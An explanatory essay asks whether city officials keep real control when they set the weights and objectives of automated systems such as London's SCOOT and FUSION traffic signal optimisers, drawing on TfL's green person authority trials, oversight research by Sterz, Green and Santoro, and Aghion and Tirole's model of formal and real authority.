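# Whether officials keep real control when they adjust the goals of automated city systems

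## How officials set the goals of a city's automated systems

Cities increasingly leave routine decisions to software, such as how long a traffic light stays green, which route a school bus takes, which benefit claims are checked again and when a public building draws power. Much of this software works by optimisation, which means it scores each available action and carries out the one that scores best. Officials can change how the software scores actions, but they do not pick the actions themselves, and opinions differ on whether this power amounts to control. Some argue that this is the right place for human control, because nobody could check every decision. Sceptics answer that the power is often nominal. Others would rather give control to institutions and residents than to any single official.

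Traffic signals are a good first example because their competing goals are easy to see. By December 2025, Bristol had chosen FUSION, a signal control system that Yunex Traffic developed with Transport for London (TfL), as Moran reported in *Bristol City Council adopts Yutraffic FUSION control technology* (2025). Edinburgh had chosen it in 2024, and Greater Manchester did so in May 2026. FUSION lets a city's own engineers set how much weight to give buses, cyclists, cars and pedestrians at a particular junction. SCOOT, the system it is replacing in London, was built around vehicles.

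### From SCOOT to FUSION

The UK's Transport Research Laboratory (TRL) developed SCOOT, short for Split Cycle Offset Optimisation Technique, in the late 1970s. Detectors in the road register approaching vehicles, and a central computer predicts the queues and tries small changes to three timings: the split (the share of green that each approach gets), the cycle (the time the lights take to run through all their stages) and the offset (the lag between green at one junction and green at the next). According to the UK government's Traffic Advisory Leaflet *The "SCOOT" Urban Traffic Control System* (1999), SCOOT reconsiders the split at every change of the lights, in steps of one to four seconds, and the cycle about every five minutes. It compares the options using a performance index, which combines the predicted vehicle delays and stops on each stretch of road.

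That index did not include pedestrians. Jackman and Hutt (2011), both at TRL, explained in *Provision for all* that the core software ran the pedestrian stage at the point in the cycle that would delay vehicles least. When traffic grew, the cycle lengthened, and pedestrians waited longer between green signals.

*Real Time Optimiser*, by Shaffi and Rudolph of the original partners, TfL and Siemens Mobility, described the plan for FUSION. The new system would still adjust split, cycle and offset, but with a different aim. It would run fast simulations of many more options and judge them by the needs of all road users, "in a policy responsive manner". According to Yunex's press release, which ITS UK carried as *Bristol City Council adopts Yunex Traffic’s real-time adaptive traffic control technology*, staff in Bristol can set separate weightings for buses, cars, lorries, ambulances, pedestrians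 and bicycles. They can do this for individual nodes, which are signalled junctions or crossings, and for links, which are the roads between them.

By 1999, traffic managers using SCOOT could already favour particular links by weighting them. The later Traffic Advisory Leaflet *Bus priority in SCOOT* (2000) explains that these weightings could not tell vehicles apart, so a bus and the cars around it gained equally. Real priority for buses needed an extra facility that detected each bus and then held the green for it or brought the next green forward. FUSION is new in that it includes the modes of travel in the score itself, each with a number that the city can change. This is an important change, but a narrower one than the publicity suggests.

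### Goals, weights and the formula between them

A *goal* is what the city wants from a system, in ordinary words, such as shorter waits for pedestrians. Software cannot act on a phrase like that. It needs an *objective function*, the formula by which it scores possible actions and picks the best one. A much simplified version for one junction (this is an illustration, not Yunex's own formula) would be:

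Score(p) = w_bus · D_bus(p) + w_car · D_car(p) + w_cycle · D_cycle(p) + w_foot · D_foot(p)

Here p is a possible plan for the lights, D_bus(p) is the total delay in seconds that the software predicts for buses under that plan, and the other D terms are the predicted totals for cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The software chooses the plan with the lowest score. Each w is a *weight*, a number that sets how much one goal counts relative to the others. With w_foot at 3 and w_car at 1, one second of a pedestrian waiting at the kerb adds as much to the score as three seconds of a car waiting in the queue. Whether raising w_foot achieves what the council hoped for depends partly on what the sensors can detect.

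In this notation SCOOT had no D_foot term, so an engineer in 1999 could not have raised the weight on pedestrians. Jackman and Hutt wrote that the engineer's main tool was to constrain the cycle time. A *constraint* is a limit that the system may not cross, whatever the weights, such as a rule that no cycle may last longer than 90 seconds. Such a cap keeps waits at the crossing down even though the formula does not include pedestrians.

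A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that the city uses in place of the thing it cares about. When TRL added pedestrian priority at junctions, local authorities had no detectors that could count people at the kerb, so the new feature could use the time between the end of the green man and the next press of the push button. On a busy crossing somebody presses it almost immediately, while on a quiet one a minute may go by, so the average interval gives a rough idea of demand. It misses people who cross without pressing the button. Jackman and Hutt recognised the problem of people crossing against the lights, and suggested that their number could itself be used to measure failure to meet pedestrians' needs. Seconds of delay are also a proxy. A council that wants more children to walk to school cares about whether the crossing feels safe, which no D term measures.

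Most settings also have a *default*, the value that applies if nobody changes it. For example, SCOOT's users can decide how full the busiest junction in an area can get before the signal cycle lengthens, but the figure is normally 90 per cent.

None of these numbers is purely technical. In *AI-powered traffic lights are coming to an intersection near you*, Mirjalili (2026) gives the example of a junction by a school at half past eight, where a line of cars, a full bus, a cyclist and a group of children are all waiting. An objective function has to rank them, and a formula without a pedestrian term still does so by giving pedestrians no weight.

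### Who turns a policy into a setting

In London, the process starts with the Mayor, whose Transport Strategy sets a target of 80 per cent of journeys on foot, by cycle or by public transport by 2041, against 63.4 per cent now, and commits the city to ending deaths and serious injuries on the roads. Managers at TfL turn these goals into something closer to an operating plan. TfL's *London on the move* (2026), with a foreword by its director of streets and network operations, ranks modes of transport by area, putting buses and active travel first in central London and also aiming to keep freight corridors reliable in outer London. The boroughs are responsible for 95 per cent of London's roads, but TfL runs the signals, so more than one set of elected politicians can claim a say in what a junction should prioritise.

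Signal engineers then have to turn the policy into numbers. In Bristol they work in the city's operations centre, where, according to Yunex, they can prioritise certain modes of transport "depending on policy choices" once the right bus gates and cycle lanes are in place. The public statements give them little guidance. In the same press release, Councillor Ed Plowden, chair of Bristol's transport committee, spoke of quick responses to congestion, fewer delays and better air. Yunex's UK managing director praised the city's active travel goals and added that most road users still travel by car. Neither said how much weight a cyclist should get relative to a driver.

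In the release that ITS UK carried as *Yunex Traffic’s FUSION real-time adaptive control solution selected by Lincolnshire County Council*, Yunex claims that a council can configure its policy commitments in the system and see them "immediately implemented". That may be a fair description of entering a number, but it leaves out the judgement about which number to enter. Researchers have tried to make that step more systematic. In *A Multilayer optimisation framework*, Toivio et al. (2020) propose a general procedure for tuning signals to whatever traffic policy a city chooses, and they tested it in simulations of an isolated junction, but someone must still express the policy in a form that the procedure can use.

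The supplier decides which settings exist before any of these people can adjust them. SCOOT's core software was identical in every city. Its pedestrian feature offered up to four priority levels, and for each level the user could enter the extra seconds of green and the limit on how saturated with vehicles the junction could become in exchange. A city could choose these values but could not add a fifth level or a different kind of trade-off.

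FUSION's supplier, Yunex, chose even what the system measures. Andy Hamilton, the product's lead owner at Yunex, described trials at 11 London sites to Stone in *Next-gen adaptive traffic management*. The developers wanted to move away from SCOOT's measure of how saturated a junction is with vehicles, and first tried a set of performance indicators. These made the cycle longer when traffic was light, so the team switched to measuring underused green time. The change was sensible, but it was the company that changed the measure, in response to tests with one customer. TfL had influence as the development partner, while Bristol, which bought the system later, presumably had much less.

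"The official" who adjusts the goals can therefore mean the elected politician, the manager or the signal engineer. The supplier's staff are not officials, though they may shape the result more than some officials do. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is actual influence over what is decided. A councillor who chairs the transport committee has formal authority, but how much real authority they have depends on the engineer, the settings menu and whether anybody reports back to the committee on how the lights have been running.

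### How much of this is running

FUSION is in live use, but on a smaller scale than announcements might suggest. In its January 2026 plan, TfL still described SCOOT, which optimises 4,300 of London's signals, as the current system. TfL had begun to install FUSION and aimed to have it at 500 sites by the end of the 2025/26 financial year and at 4,350 by the end of 2030/31. In June 2024, TfL (2024) announced that it had moved almost 4,000 junctions and 1,500 pedestrian crossings to a new control platform, but this was not the launch of FUSION, which TfL said "can replace" SCOOT on that platform.

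Tees Valley in north-east England offers firmer evidence because the statement comes from the authority rather than the company. Tees Valley Combined Authority's *New technology to slash delays and boost bus reliability* (2025) reported FUSION at 40 per cent of eligible sites in August 2025. Reports from elsewhere mainly described purchases. Edinburgh bought the system for a single corridor in an area with poor air quality. Arminas (2024) reported that the city had introduced it there, but in the release that ITS UK carried as *Yunex Traffic’s FUSION adaptive control solution selected by City of Edinburgh*, the council's engineer was still looking forward to delivering it. Kurrant's *Greater Manchester Deploys Adaptive Traffic Control to Advance Bee Network Goals* (2026) uses "deploys" in the headline, but the article describes a selection.

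The performance figures need the same care, because they all come from FUSION's supplier or from authorities that bought it. According to Intertraffic, Hamilton, speaking for the supplier, said journey times were 3 to 14 per cent shorter in a Hampshire trial. TfL's plan gives an improvement of 5 to 14 per cent, and Traffic Technology Today reports TfL's estimates of up to 14 per cent less delay and £1 billion in benefits. Tees Valley reported that average daily delay fell by almost a third, and by 54 per cent in the afternoon rush, but these were early results from one busy junction. The figures also compare FUSION with whatever ran before it, whereas comparing FUSION with and without a higher weight on pedestrians would be more relevant to what officials control.

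### Ways of overseeing such a system

In *case-by-case oversight*, often called "human in the loop", a person reviews or approves individual decisions. For example, a benefits officer reads each claim that the software has flagged before anyone stops a payment. This is not possible for traffic lights, because the software re-evaluates its timings at every change of stage, at thousands of junctions. The 1999 Traffic Advisory Leaflet listed as one of SCOOT's merits that the system did not need an operator's full-time attention.

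Staff can instead watch the system run and step in when something goes wrong, an arrangement that many writers call "human on the loop". They step in with an *override*, which sets aside, pauses or reverses the system's decision. A fire station can call up a run of green lights for an engine, and TfL's control centre responds to incidents on the road. However, the 2000 Traffic Advisory Leaflet recommended that cities keep overrides for emergency vehicles and infrequent services such as trams, because frequent, uncontrolled overriding was likely to be very disruptive. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a 2025 paper, argues more generally that having a person in or on the loop guarantees little when the system works at a speed and scale beyond human abilities.

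FUSION's weights make *goal-setting oversight*, sometimes called "human over the loop", possible. A person sets the objectives and reviews the overall results, but does not intervene in individual decisions. The review matters as much as setting the objectives. A council that chooses weights once and never looks at the waiting times afterwards has configured the system without overseeing it.

### A test for meaningful oversight

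In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give the most usable account of what an official needs to have real control. They draw on computer science, law, philosophy and psychology. Their concept of oversight is broad enough to apply here because it covers intervening while a system runs, reversing faulty decisions and adjusting parameters to improve results. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person meets four conditions.

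- *Causal power.* The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, or a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. A weight that an engineer can change without moving any light would belong here. An option that is real but unattractive would not.
- *Epistemic access.* The person knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what they would lead to. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary. A councillor need not understand the simulations, but should know roughly who will wait longer if buses wait less.
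- *Self-control.* The person can decide for any course of action that is open and follow it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- *Fitting intentions.* The person wants to do what the role requires. Their example of a conflict is a personnel manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfairness in the hiring software. A traffic manager whose own performance review turns on car journey times would be in a similar position.

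On their account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight is responsibility plus the right intentions. The conditions also interact. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's advice, or to miss what it misses, without enough checking. It first weakens a person's knowledge of the situation, and after a long run without mishaps it can turn into carelessness. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The experiment shows how overseers see themselves, not how well they oversee, but it suggests that an official with a token power may also lose the sense of understanding what is going on.

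Effectiveness comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. A harder problem for a city is that they define the conditions for one person, while a city spreads them along a chain of people: the councillor has the intentions, the engineer has access to the settings, and the supplier knows best what the settings do. The definition allows several people to share responsibility, but only if each of them has the power, the knowledge and the self-control. It does not cover responsibility that a group holds as a group, though Sterz and colleagues say that one could adapt it. As the definition stands, all four conditions might be present somewhere in Bristol's chain without any one person meeting all four.

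Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) works better for chains. They wrote about autonomous weapons and considered the whole arrangement of people and machine. Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that control engineers traditionally look at the causal link between controller and machine, whereas tracking concerns whether the machine's behaviour changes along with its controllers' reasons. If a council stops caring about car queues and starts caring about the walk to school, the traffic lights should behave differently. Anyone applying the condition must first decide whose reasons count, which in London could mean the Mayor's, a borough's or those of the people who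 live by the junction.

The second condition, *tracing*, is that a system's actions should be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person who designs it or interacts with it. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, quotes this wording from the 2018 paper. In one respect, this is easier for a city to meet than the four conditions, because the person doesn't have to be an official. A developer at Yunex who understood how the weights affect pedestrians might satisfy it even if nobody at city hall did. For officials to be the ones in control, the system's actions would have to be traceable to the understanding of at least one of them.

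## The case that setting the goals keeps officials in control

Defenders of goal-setting oversight think an official can meet that standard without reviewing any individual decisions. They argue first that no team of officials could approve every decision. A junction with a 90-second cycle goes through its stages 960 times a day. If all 4,300 of the London signals that SCOOT optimises ran at that pace, they would complete about four million cycles a day, and each cycle involves several choices about when to change the lights. A team that checked a sample of these choices would have no influence over the rest. In a system such as FUSION, however, the weights in the objective function affect every choice. On this view, officials should exercise their judgement through the objective function because it is the only place where that judgement can affect all the choices.

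### Supervisory control and society in the loop

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power settled on this division of labour decades ago and call it *supervisory control*. The National Research Council's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a US workshop report, defines it as the human activity of "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting" processes that otherwise run automatically. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which operators are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer" that itself controls the process.

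Inagaki (2018), in *監視制御とは* ("What is supervisory control?"), divides the machine into two computers. The first interprets the person's instruction and passes it to the second, which sits close to the process and controls it from moment to moment. Signals about the process travel back the same way, and the first computer presents them in a form the person can understand. The person decides what the system should do and uses this information to check whether it is doing it. In a traffic control centre, the engineer's screen would correspond to the first computer and the equipment that changes the lights to the second.

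Rahwan, then at the MIT Media Lab, argued that a human in the loop is enough when goals are "uncontested" and common to everyone. Everyone on an aircraft, for example, wants it to land safely. Systems with broad effects on society, such as those that run a city, affect people who want different things. For these he proposed putting *society in the loop*, which he summed up as a human in the loop plus a social contract. Society has to settle how far to trade one value against another, and who gets the benefits and bears the costs. His example is the speed limit. A limit of zero would end accidents but make driving useless, so regulators look for a balance that people will accept and revise it as they learn. Rahwan wrote that this kind of oversight "looks more like public feedback on regulations and legislations" than like correcting frequent small decisions.

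His account supports intervening by changing a system's goal. It gives weaker support to leaving that goal to officials, because he wants the values of society as a whole to guide such systems. A defender of officials can cite his description of representative government, in which citizens stay out of the details but can replace the people in charge. A councillor who answers to voters for the weights a traffic system uses at a junction would fit that description reasonably well.

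### What officials gain from an explicit objective

A signal engineer who adjusts timings by hand can favour cars for years without anyone putting the preference into words. An objective function makes this harder because it cannot rank two timing plans until each goal has a numerical weight. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues made this argument in detail in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), about decisions such as hiring, university admission and bail, where people may lie about their reasons or not know them. With an algorithm, an investigator can ask which outcome its developers chose for it to predict, which data they gave it, and whether a different fact about the applicant would have changed the result. Their example of conflicting goals is a college where admitting more minority students would lower average first-year grades. They wrote that the algorithm "precisely quantifies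 this tradeoff" and that "we must now articulate a choice".

In the *Science* article *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, Coyle and Weller (2020) similarly argued that having to state objectives may expose policy trade-offs that were previously "implicit and obscured". Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* describes how this might work with bail. An algorithm might reduce the prison population but still recommend denying bail to a higher proportion of people from minority groups. Officials who see this can add a constraint, such as requiring that equal proportions of each group get bail. Some scholars believe that even with such a constraint, the algorithm would do better than human judges.

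The software alone does not guarantee any of this. Kleinberg and colleagues warned that the benefits "do not happen automatically", and want the law to require developers to keep the training data and every other component for inspection. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns of "values laundering", in which software settles a conflict of values without human participation and the result looks neutral. It proposes that software show who wins and who loses under each policy and leave the choice to democratic institutions, which is close to what defenders of goal-setting want. A weight can help officials make that choice or hide it. If the weight is a supplier's default and nobody in the city discusses it, the formula contains a choice that no official has made.

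Changing an objective also affects every case at once, whereas a hundred benefits officers may each interpret the same memo differently. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, start from the well-documented errors and biases of human administration, and advise administrators to ask whether an automated tool is likely to do better than the status quo. The comparison is fair, though a badly chosen number also applies to every case. Defenders can answer that one wrong number is easier to find and correct than the individual habits of a hundred officers, provided somebody checks the results. FUSION complicates the argument because engineers can set its weights separately for each junction. A city that does this gains local judgement but may lose some consistency.

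Leaving the calculation to the machine also frees officials to think about priorities. People are poor at searching through thousands of combinations, which is why Boston turned to an algorithm for its school bus routes and start times. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on pre-trial release in New York, where an algorithm separated high-risk from low-risk defendants better than the existing process did. By detaining the riskiest people first, the city could in principle have jailed 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. Somebody would still have to decide whether to use the better predictions to jail fewer people or to reduce crime, and defenders want officials to spend their time on questions like that.

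*AllotNet* (2026), a recent design for distributing humanitarian aid, has the machine rank cases and build a queue, while a person sets the weights, which anyone can read directly. The person can also veto a decision and ask for the reasons behind it. Its main rule is that the system "may not reject anyone on its own". The design combines goal-setting with case-by-case oversight on the grounds that automation should advance slowly where a mistake could deprive someone of aid. Its developers validated the model on a synthetic population, and it has no record in the field. Even so, it suggests that some people who favour readable weights think they are not enough when a decision concerns an individual. A benefit check might need a veto over individual cases that a traffic signal does not.

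A written objective also gives auditors and opponents something to examine. According to The Regulatory Review's *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, US freedom of information law may protect some details of an algorithm, but "the basic terms of an algorithm's objective function will always remain disclosable". If that is right, a resident could find out that a city values one minute of a driver's time as much as three minutes of a pedestrian's, and complain at a council meeting.

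A resident who knew the formula still would not know how long people wait. Kleinberg and colleagues say that nobody can work out what an algorithm will do by reading its code, and that one has to run it. Rahwan also wants auditors to study behaviour, for example by giving a driverless car simulated traffic scenarios to see whether it protects passengers at the expense of pedestrians. Because software might behave differently under test, as the emissions controls in some cars did, he wants monitoring to continue on real roads. A published weight is useful to an auditor mainly as a statement of intent to compare with what the lights do.

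### What suppliers promised

Companies have sold this idea to cities in much the same terms. In *Embracing machine learning to keep us all moving* (2019), a post on a UK government blog, the traffic sensor company VivaCity complained that the best signal control algorithms dated from the 1980s and responded to "lumps of metal". Its own sensors could tell pedestrians and cyclists from vehicles. "The system we are building will allow policy makers to decide the objective," the company wrote. A city would be able to rank road users, give priority to emergency vehicles, or minimise emissions around a school instead of maximising traffic flow.

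This was a promise about a product still in development, but it acknowledged that a city has to choose. Transport for London's *Delivering the next generation of urban traffic management*, which announced the contract that led to FUSION, was vaguer. TfL conceded that its existing system was struggling to optimise for everyone, and promised that better software would let the lights "work for everyone". Software can benefit everyone up to a point by reducing waste. Beyond that point, giving one group more green time means giving another group less, and somebody has to decide which group gets less.

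### London's green man authority

TfL has published measurements from one change of goal. An ordinary crossing away from a junction shows green to vehicles until a pedestrian presses the button. Under *green man authority*, which TfL later renamed green person authority, pedestrians have the green until a detector registers an approaching vehicle. Rogers and Treen (2019), who both worked at TfL, described in *Green Man Authority* how the policy reached the street. The Mayor's 2018 strategy put walking first, and TfL's Walking Action Plan of that July promised to try the technique at ten locations. A TfL team then wrote six requirements. The crossing should:

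- default to the pedestrian stage when there is no traffic;
- be able to run this way day and night;
- change for an arriving vehicle once the minimum times have passed;
- work like a traditional crossing when traffic is heavy;
- seem no different to the people using it;
- benefit pedestrians with only a marginal impact on road users.

TfL's engineers turned these into signal logic, which required further choices about priorities. On Queens Road in Wimbledon, buses would have triggered the distant detectors and then pulled in at a stop, needlessly taking green time from pedestrians. The engineers moved the detectors past the stops, accepting that vehicles would wait longer. The first sites ranged from a crossing beside Guy's Hospital, with 5,507 pedestrians and 410 vehicles in a day, to one near Imperial Wharf station, with 491 pedestrians and 12,976 vehicles. This first round helped pedestrians,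 but the data on people's behaviour were inconclusive, and TfL switched the technique off at four locations.

TfL reported on a second, larger trial in *Green Person Authority* (2021). It switched on 18 crossings in May and June 2021, from Bishopsgate in the City to suburban roads such as Wrythe Lane. It picked places with suitable equipment and room for detectors, near schools, shops and stations where it expected many pedestrians. Before and after the change, surveyors counted vehicles and recorded who obeyed the signals at 16 sites on weekdays and nine at weekends. TfL also compared journey times for buses and general traffic.

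Pedestrians got an average of 56 more minutes of green between 7am and 7pm. At the average crossing, they saved a combined 1.3 hours a day, which would be a little over two seconds each if 2,000 people used it. Compliance with the signals rose by an average of 13 per cent, and improved in 47 of the 57 periods surveyed. The largest increase in journey time was 9 seconds for buses and 11 seconds for general traffic, which TfL attributed to normal fluctuation. TfL did not measure cyclists' journey times.

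The extra green time is the most certain of these results because it follows almost directly from the new rule. The others are less certain, partly because TfL was evaluating its own project. It also described no comparison crossings and had delayed the start until traffic began to recover from the pandemic, so some of the change between the surveys may have had other causes.

The gains also depended heavily on traffic. Crossings with fewer than 7,000 vehicles in the 12 hours gained 60 to 120 minutes of pedestrian green, while busier ones gained only 10 to 35. At some sites TfL tried a stronger version, which returned the green to pedestrians after a fixed maximum wait even when vehicles kept coming. Red-light running by drivers became significantly worse in five of the survey periods, all at sites with this feature. TfL thought drivers either believed the lights were faulty or would not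 accept the wait, and it removed the feature everywhere. It also switched off the Bishopsgate crossing, where many more cyclists were riding through red lights.

Stephen Edwards of the walking charity Living Streets said in Transport for London's *New TfL data shows success of innovative 'pedestrian priority' traffic signals* (2022) that the change "gives power back to pedestrians". It did so where drivers had little to lose, because the sixth requirement ruled out serious disruption to traffic from the start. The trial therefore gives little evidence of what happens when a city asks drivers to give up a lot. TfL was still adding crossings as of March 2025, according to Ames's *TfL adds more green by default pedestrian crossings* (2025). The 18 in the trial were under one per cent of the roughly 2,300 standalone crossings London had in 2019.

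### What the argument takes for granted

The case for goal-setting assumes that changing a system's goal changes what happens on the street. It did in the London trial, but TfL had installed new detectors and rewritten the logic of the crossings, at an estimated cost of £554,000. Raising the pedestrian weight in an existing optimiser is a much smaller change. The trial is good evidence that a city can change what its signals are for, but weaker evidence that adjusting a weight is enough to do it.

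The argument also depends on officials knowing what they are choosing. TfL's staff had counted pedestrians and vehicles at the first sites and learned from the trials that the benefit shrank above 7,000 vehicles. A councillor choosing between two weights may have no comparable evidence.

Finally, the choice has to belong to the officials. Mulligan and Bamberger observe in *Procurement as Policy* that US agencies buy machine-learning systems from outside suppliers, and that both the agencies and the public have little say in the design and even know little about it. TfL could write its own requirements and have its contractors, Siemens and Telent, build to them. Few cities have the engineers or the buying power to do the same.

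## The case that the power to set goals can be control in name only

A council without engineers like London's can still announce that its officials set the priorities, but sceptics doubt that such an announcement means much. Their most thorough evidence concerns the power to review an algorithm's individual decisions, so it needs care when applied to the power to set weights and objectives.

### Green's survey of oversight policies

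Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were guidance, and ten concerned controversial risk scores in the United States. Criminal courts use such scores for defendants, and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses them for reports of child neglect.

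Twenty of the 41 policies restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does where the effects on a person are legal or similarly significant. Fourteen require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the algorithm. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful", though they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information.

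Green's first finding is that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Giving reviewers real discretion does not solve the problem either, because people are bad at telling which outputs are wrong. Police in London judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions did depart from their risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm had recommended for release. Green acknowledges some contrary evidence, including an evaluation in Allegheny County where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He attributes the general difficulty to governments adopting algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then asking the same staff to catch the mistakes.

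Green's second finding is that requiring oversight lends legitimacy to faulty systems. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score cannot improve sentencing, and so is useless, unless it changes some sentences. The court was worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, but it responded by relying on judges' discretion, which did not make COMPAS more accurate.

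Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Humanwashing*, comparing the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision tasks and when the AI was already better than the people. This is a demanding comparison, since an official working with AI can do better than an official alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

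### How far the findings apply to setting goals

In a footnote, Green limits "human oversight" to judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. That definition excludes a councillor raising the weight given to pedestrians. How much a pedestrian's minute should count against a driver's is a question of values, which software can't answer better than she can, so the mismatch of skills does not arise. Green also gives a reason to favour oversight through goal-setting. If an algorithm leaves out something that matters, he wants the agency to change the algorithm or stop using it rather than rely on staff to correct its output case by case.

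However, the councillor's question is never purely about values. To choose between a weight of two and a weight of three, she needs a forecast of how long everyone would wait under each, which will probably come from the supplier's software. Deciding whether to believe that forecast is much closer to the task that Green says people do badly. His evidence is about people reading individual predictions, but it is reasonable to infer that the problem extends to forecasts like this one.

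The finding about legitimacy applies more easily here. A council can answer complaints about a junction by saying that officials control the priorities, and this may reassure residents even if no official has looked at the numbers since the supplier installed them. Green's remedy, which involves public approval before an agency adopts an algorithm, is meant to prevent such unfounded reassurance.

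### Santoro's oversight fallacy

In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026), a professor of management at Santa Clara University, uses the term *oversight fallacy* for the mistake of attaching accountability to visible outcomes when the important choices were made earlier, when the system was designed and authorised. He thinks that many troubling outcomes occur when a system works exactly as its designers intended. Somebody chose the objectives, the data and the trade-offs, and an official who approves the outputs may never see the weights behind them.

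A defender of goal-setting can agree with him so far, since he is explaining why reviewing outputs is not enough. His main example is harder for them to accept. A mid-sized city buys a platform from an imaginary company, Zenith Urban Intelligence, to coordinate traffic, energy, sanitation, public safety and budgeting. The early results are good, so the city authorises an update that lets the platform set its own *intermediate objectives*, the smaller targets it pursues on the way to the overall goals. For instance, a platform with the goal of cutting repair costs might adopt the target of repairing the roads where each pound spent now saves the most later. Nobody at the council would have voted for that target, or for its effect on the districts where repairs save less.

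In Santoro's story, investment gradually moves towards neighbourhoods that were already doing well. Police patrols increase where the records show more incidents, the extra officers record more incidents, and the new records reinforce the platform's predictions. No single decision is clearly wrong, but parts of the system adjust automatically to reconcile competing goals, and eventually no official can fully explain how the system balanced them.

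The officials in this city still have their formal powers and could presumably change one of the overall goals. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they have some causal power left but have lost epistemic access, because they could not say who would gain or lose from the change. Santoro distinguishes administrative errors in such a system, such as poor calibration or badly chosen data, from the political error of never deciding how to weigh equity against efficiency. Residents take their complaints to elected politicians, who may find that the matter was settled years earlier, when the system was designed.

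Zenith is hypothetical, and Santoro says that public administration has not yet fully adopted platforms that integrate so many functions. FUSION is much more modest. It balances modes of travel within one service, and engineers enter the weights. Santoro's scenario also depends on one permission, which a city can refuse or limit, and he wants cities to build limits into these systems before deploying them. The example is weak evidence about present systems, but it identifies a point at which setting the goals would no longer be enough to keep control.

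### A model of formal and real authority

Officials can also lose influence without giving a system any new powers. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how this happens between a superior and a subordinate. The superior has formal authority, so she can always overrule the subordinate's proposal. But if he knows far more than she does and wants roughly the same things, she will usually accept it, and real authority passes to him. The paper is about human organisations, but its model also works if the superior is an official and the subordinate is software.

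There are several options, which look identical at the start, and at least one is so bad that nobody would want to choose blindly. The official studies the options and learns what each is worth with probability E. She then picks her own best option, which has the value B. With probability 1 − E she learns nothing. In that case she accepts the system's proposal if it has one, which happens with probability e. On average the proposal is worth a share α of her own best option, so α measures how closely the system's choices match what she wants. Her expected value is:

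V = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − (cost of studying)

Setting B to 1, assuming that the system always has a proposal (e = 1) and leaving out the cost of studying gives:

V = E + (1 − E)α

Suppose that E is 0.2 and α is 0.8. Then V = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. The official gets 84 per cent of the best possible result, although she decides only one case in five and the system in effect decides the other four. If she studied one case in five without the system's proposals, she would get only 20 per cent.

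When the official studies a case she would otherwise have approved without study, she replaces a proposal worth α with an option worth 1, so she gains 1 − α. This gain is 0.2 when α is 0.8 but only 0.05 when α is 0.95, so she has less reason to check a better system.

Suppose, for illustration, that the burden of studying is E²/2, so each extra bit of study adds more burden than the last. The official then does best to stop where the added burden of a little more study, E, equals the gain, 1 − α.

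| Value of the system's proposals (α) | Share of cases the official studies (E) | Average result, before the cost of studying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 20% | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 0.95 |

As the system improves, the official gets better results and makes fewer decisions, even if she is never lazy or careless. Aghion and Tirole found that she also checks less when she has more activities to supervise or less time to decide. If the proposals are good enough and the deadline is short enough, her best choice is to accept them without checking.

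The averages don't show how losses are spread across cases, which matters to the people affected. An α of 0.8 could mean that every proposal is slightly worse than the official's own choice. In a special case that Aghion and Tirole describe, four proposals in five are exactly what she would have chosen and the fifth is worth nothing to her. An official who studies one case in five would then let through 16 worthless proposals in every hundred. At a junction that might be tolerable, because a driver who waits too long today may get through quickly tomorrow. If the cases are benefit claims, 16 people lose out, and the average of 0.84 does not compensate them.

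The model also assumes that the official knows α. She can learn it only by checking the system, and a good system discourages checking. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people who get direct answers from a system rely on it more over time and then miss even obvious errors. The value of α can also change after the city buys the system. Caprotti, Cugurullo and colleagues (2024), in *Why does urban Artificial Intelligence (AI) matter for urban studies?*, note that the software behind urban AI changes constantly in use, unlike hardware, which a regulator can treat as a finished product. A council that tested its system thoroughly in the first year might be relying on an out-of-date figure by the third.

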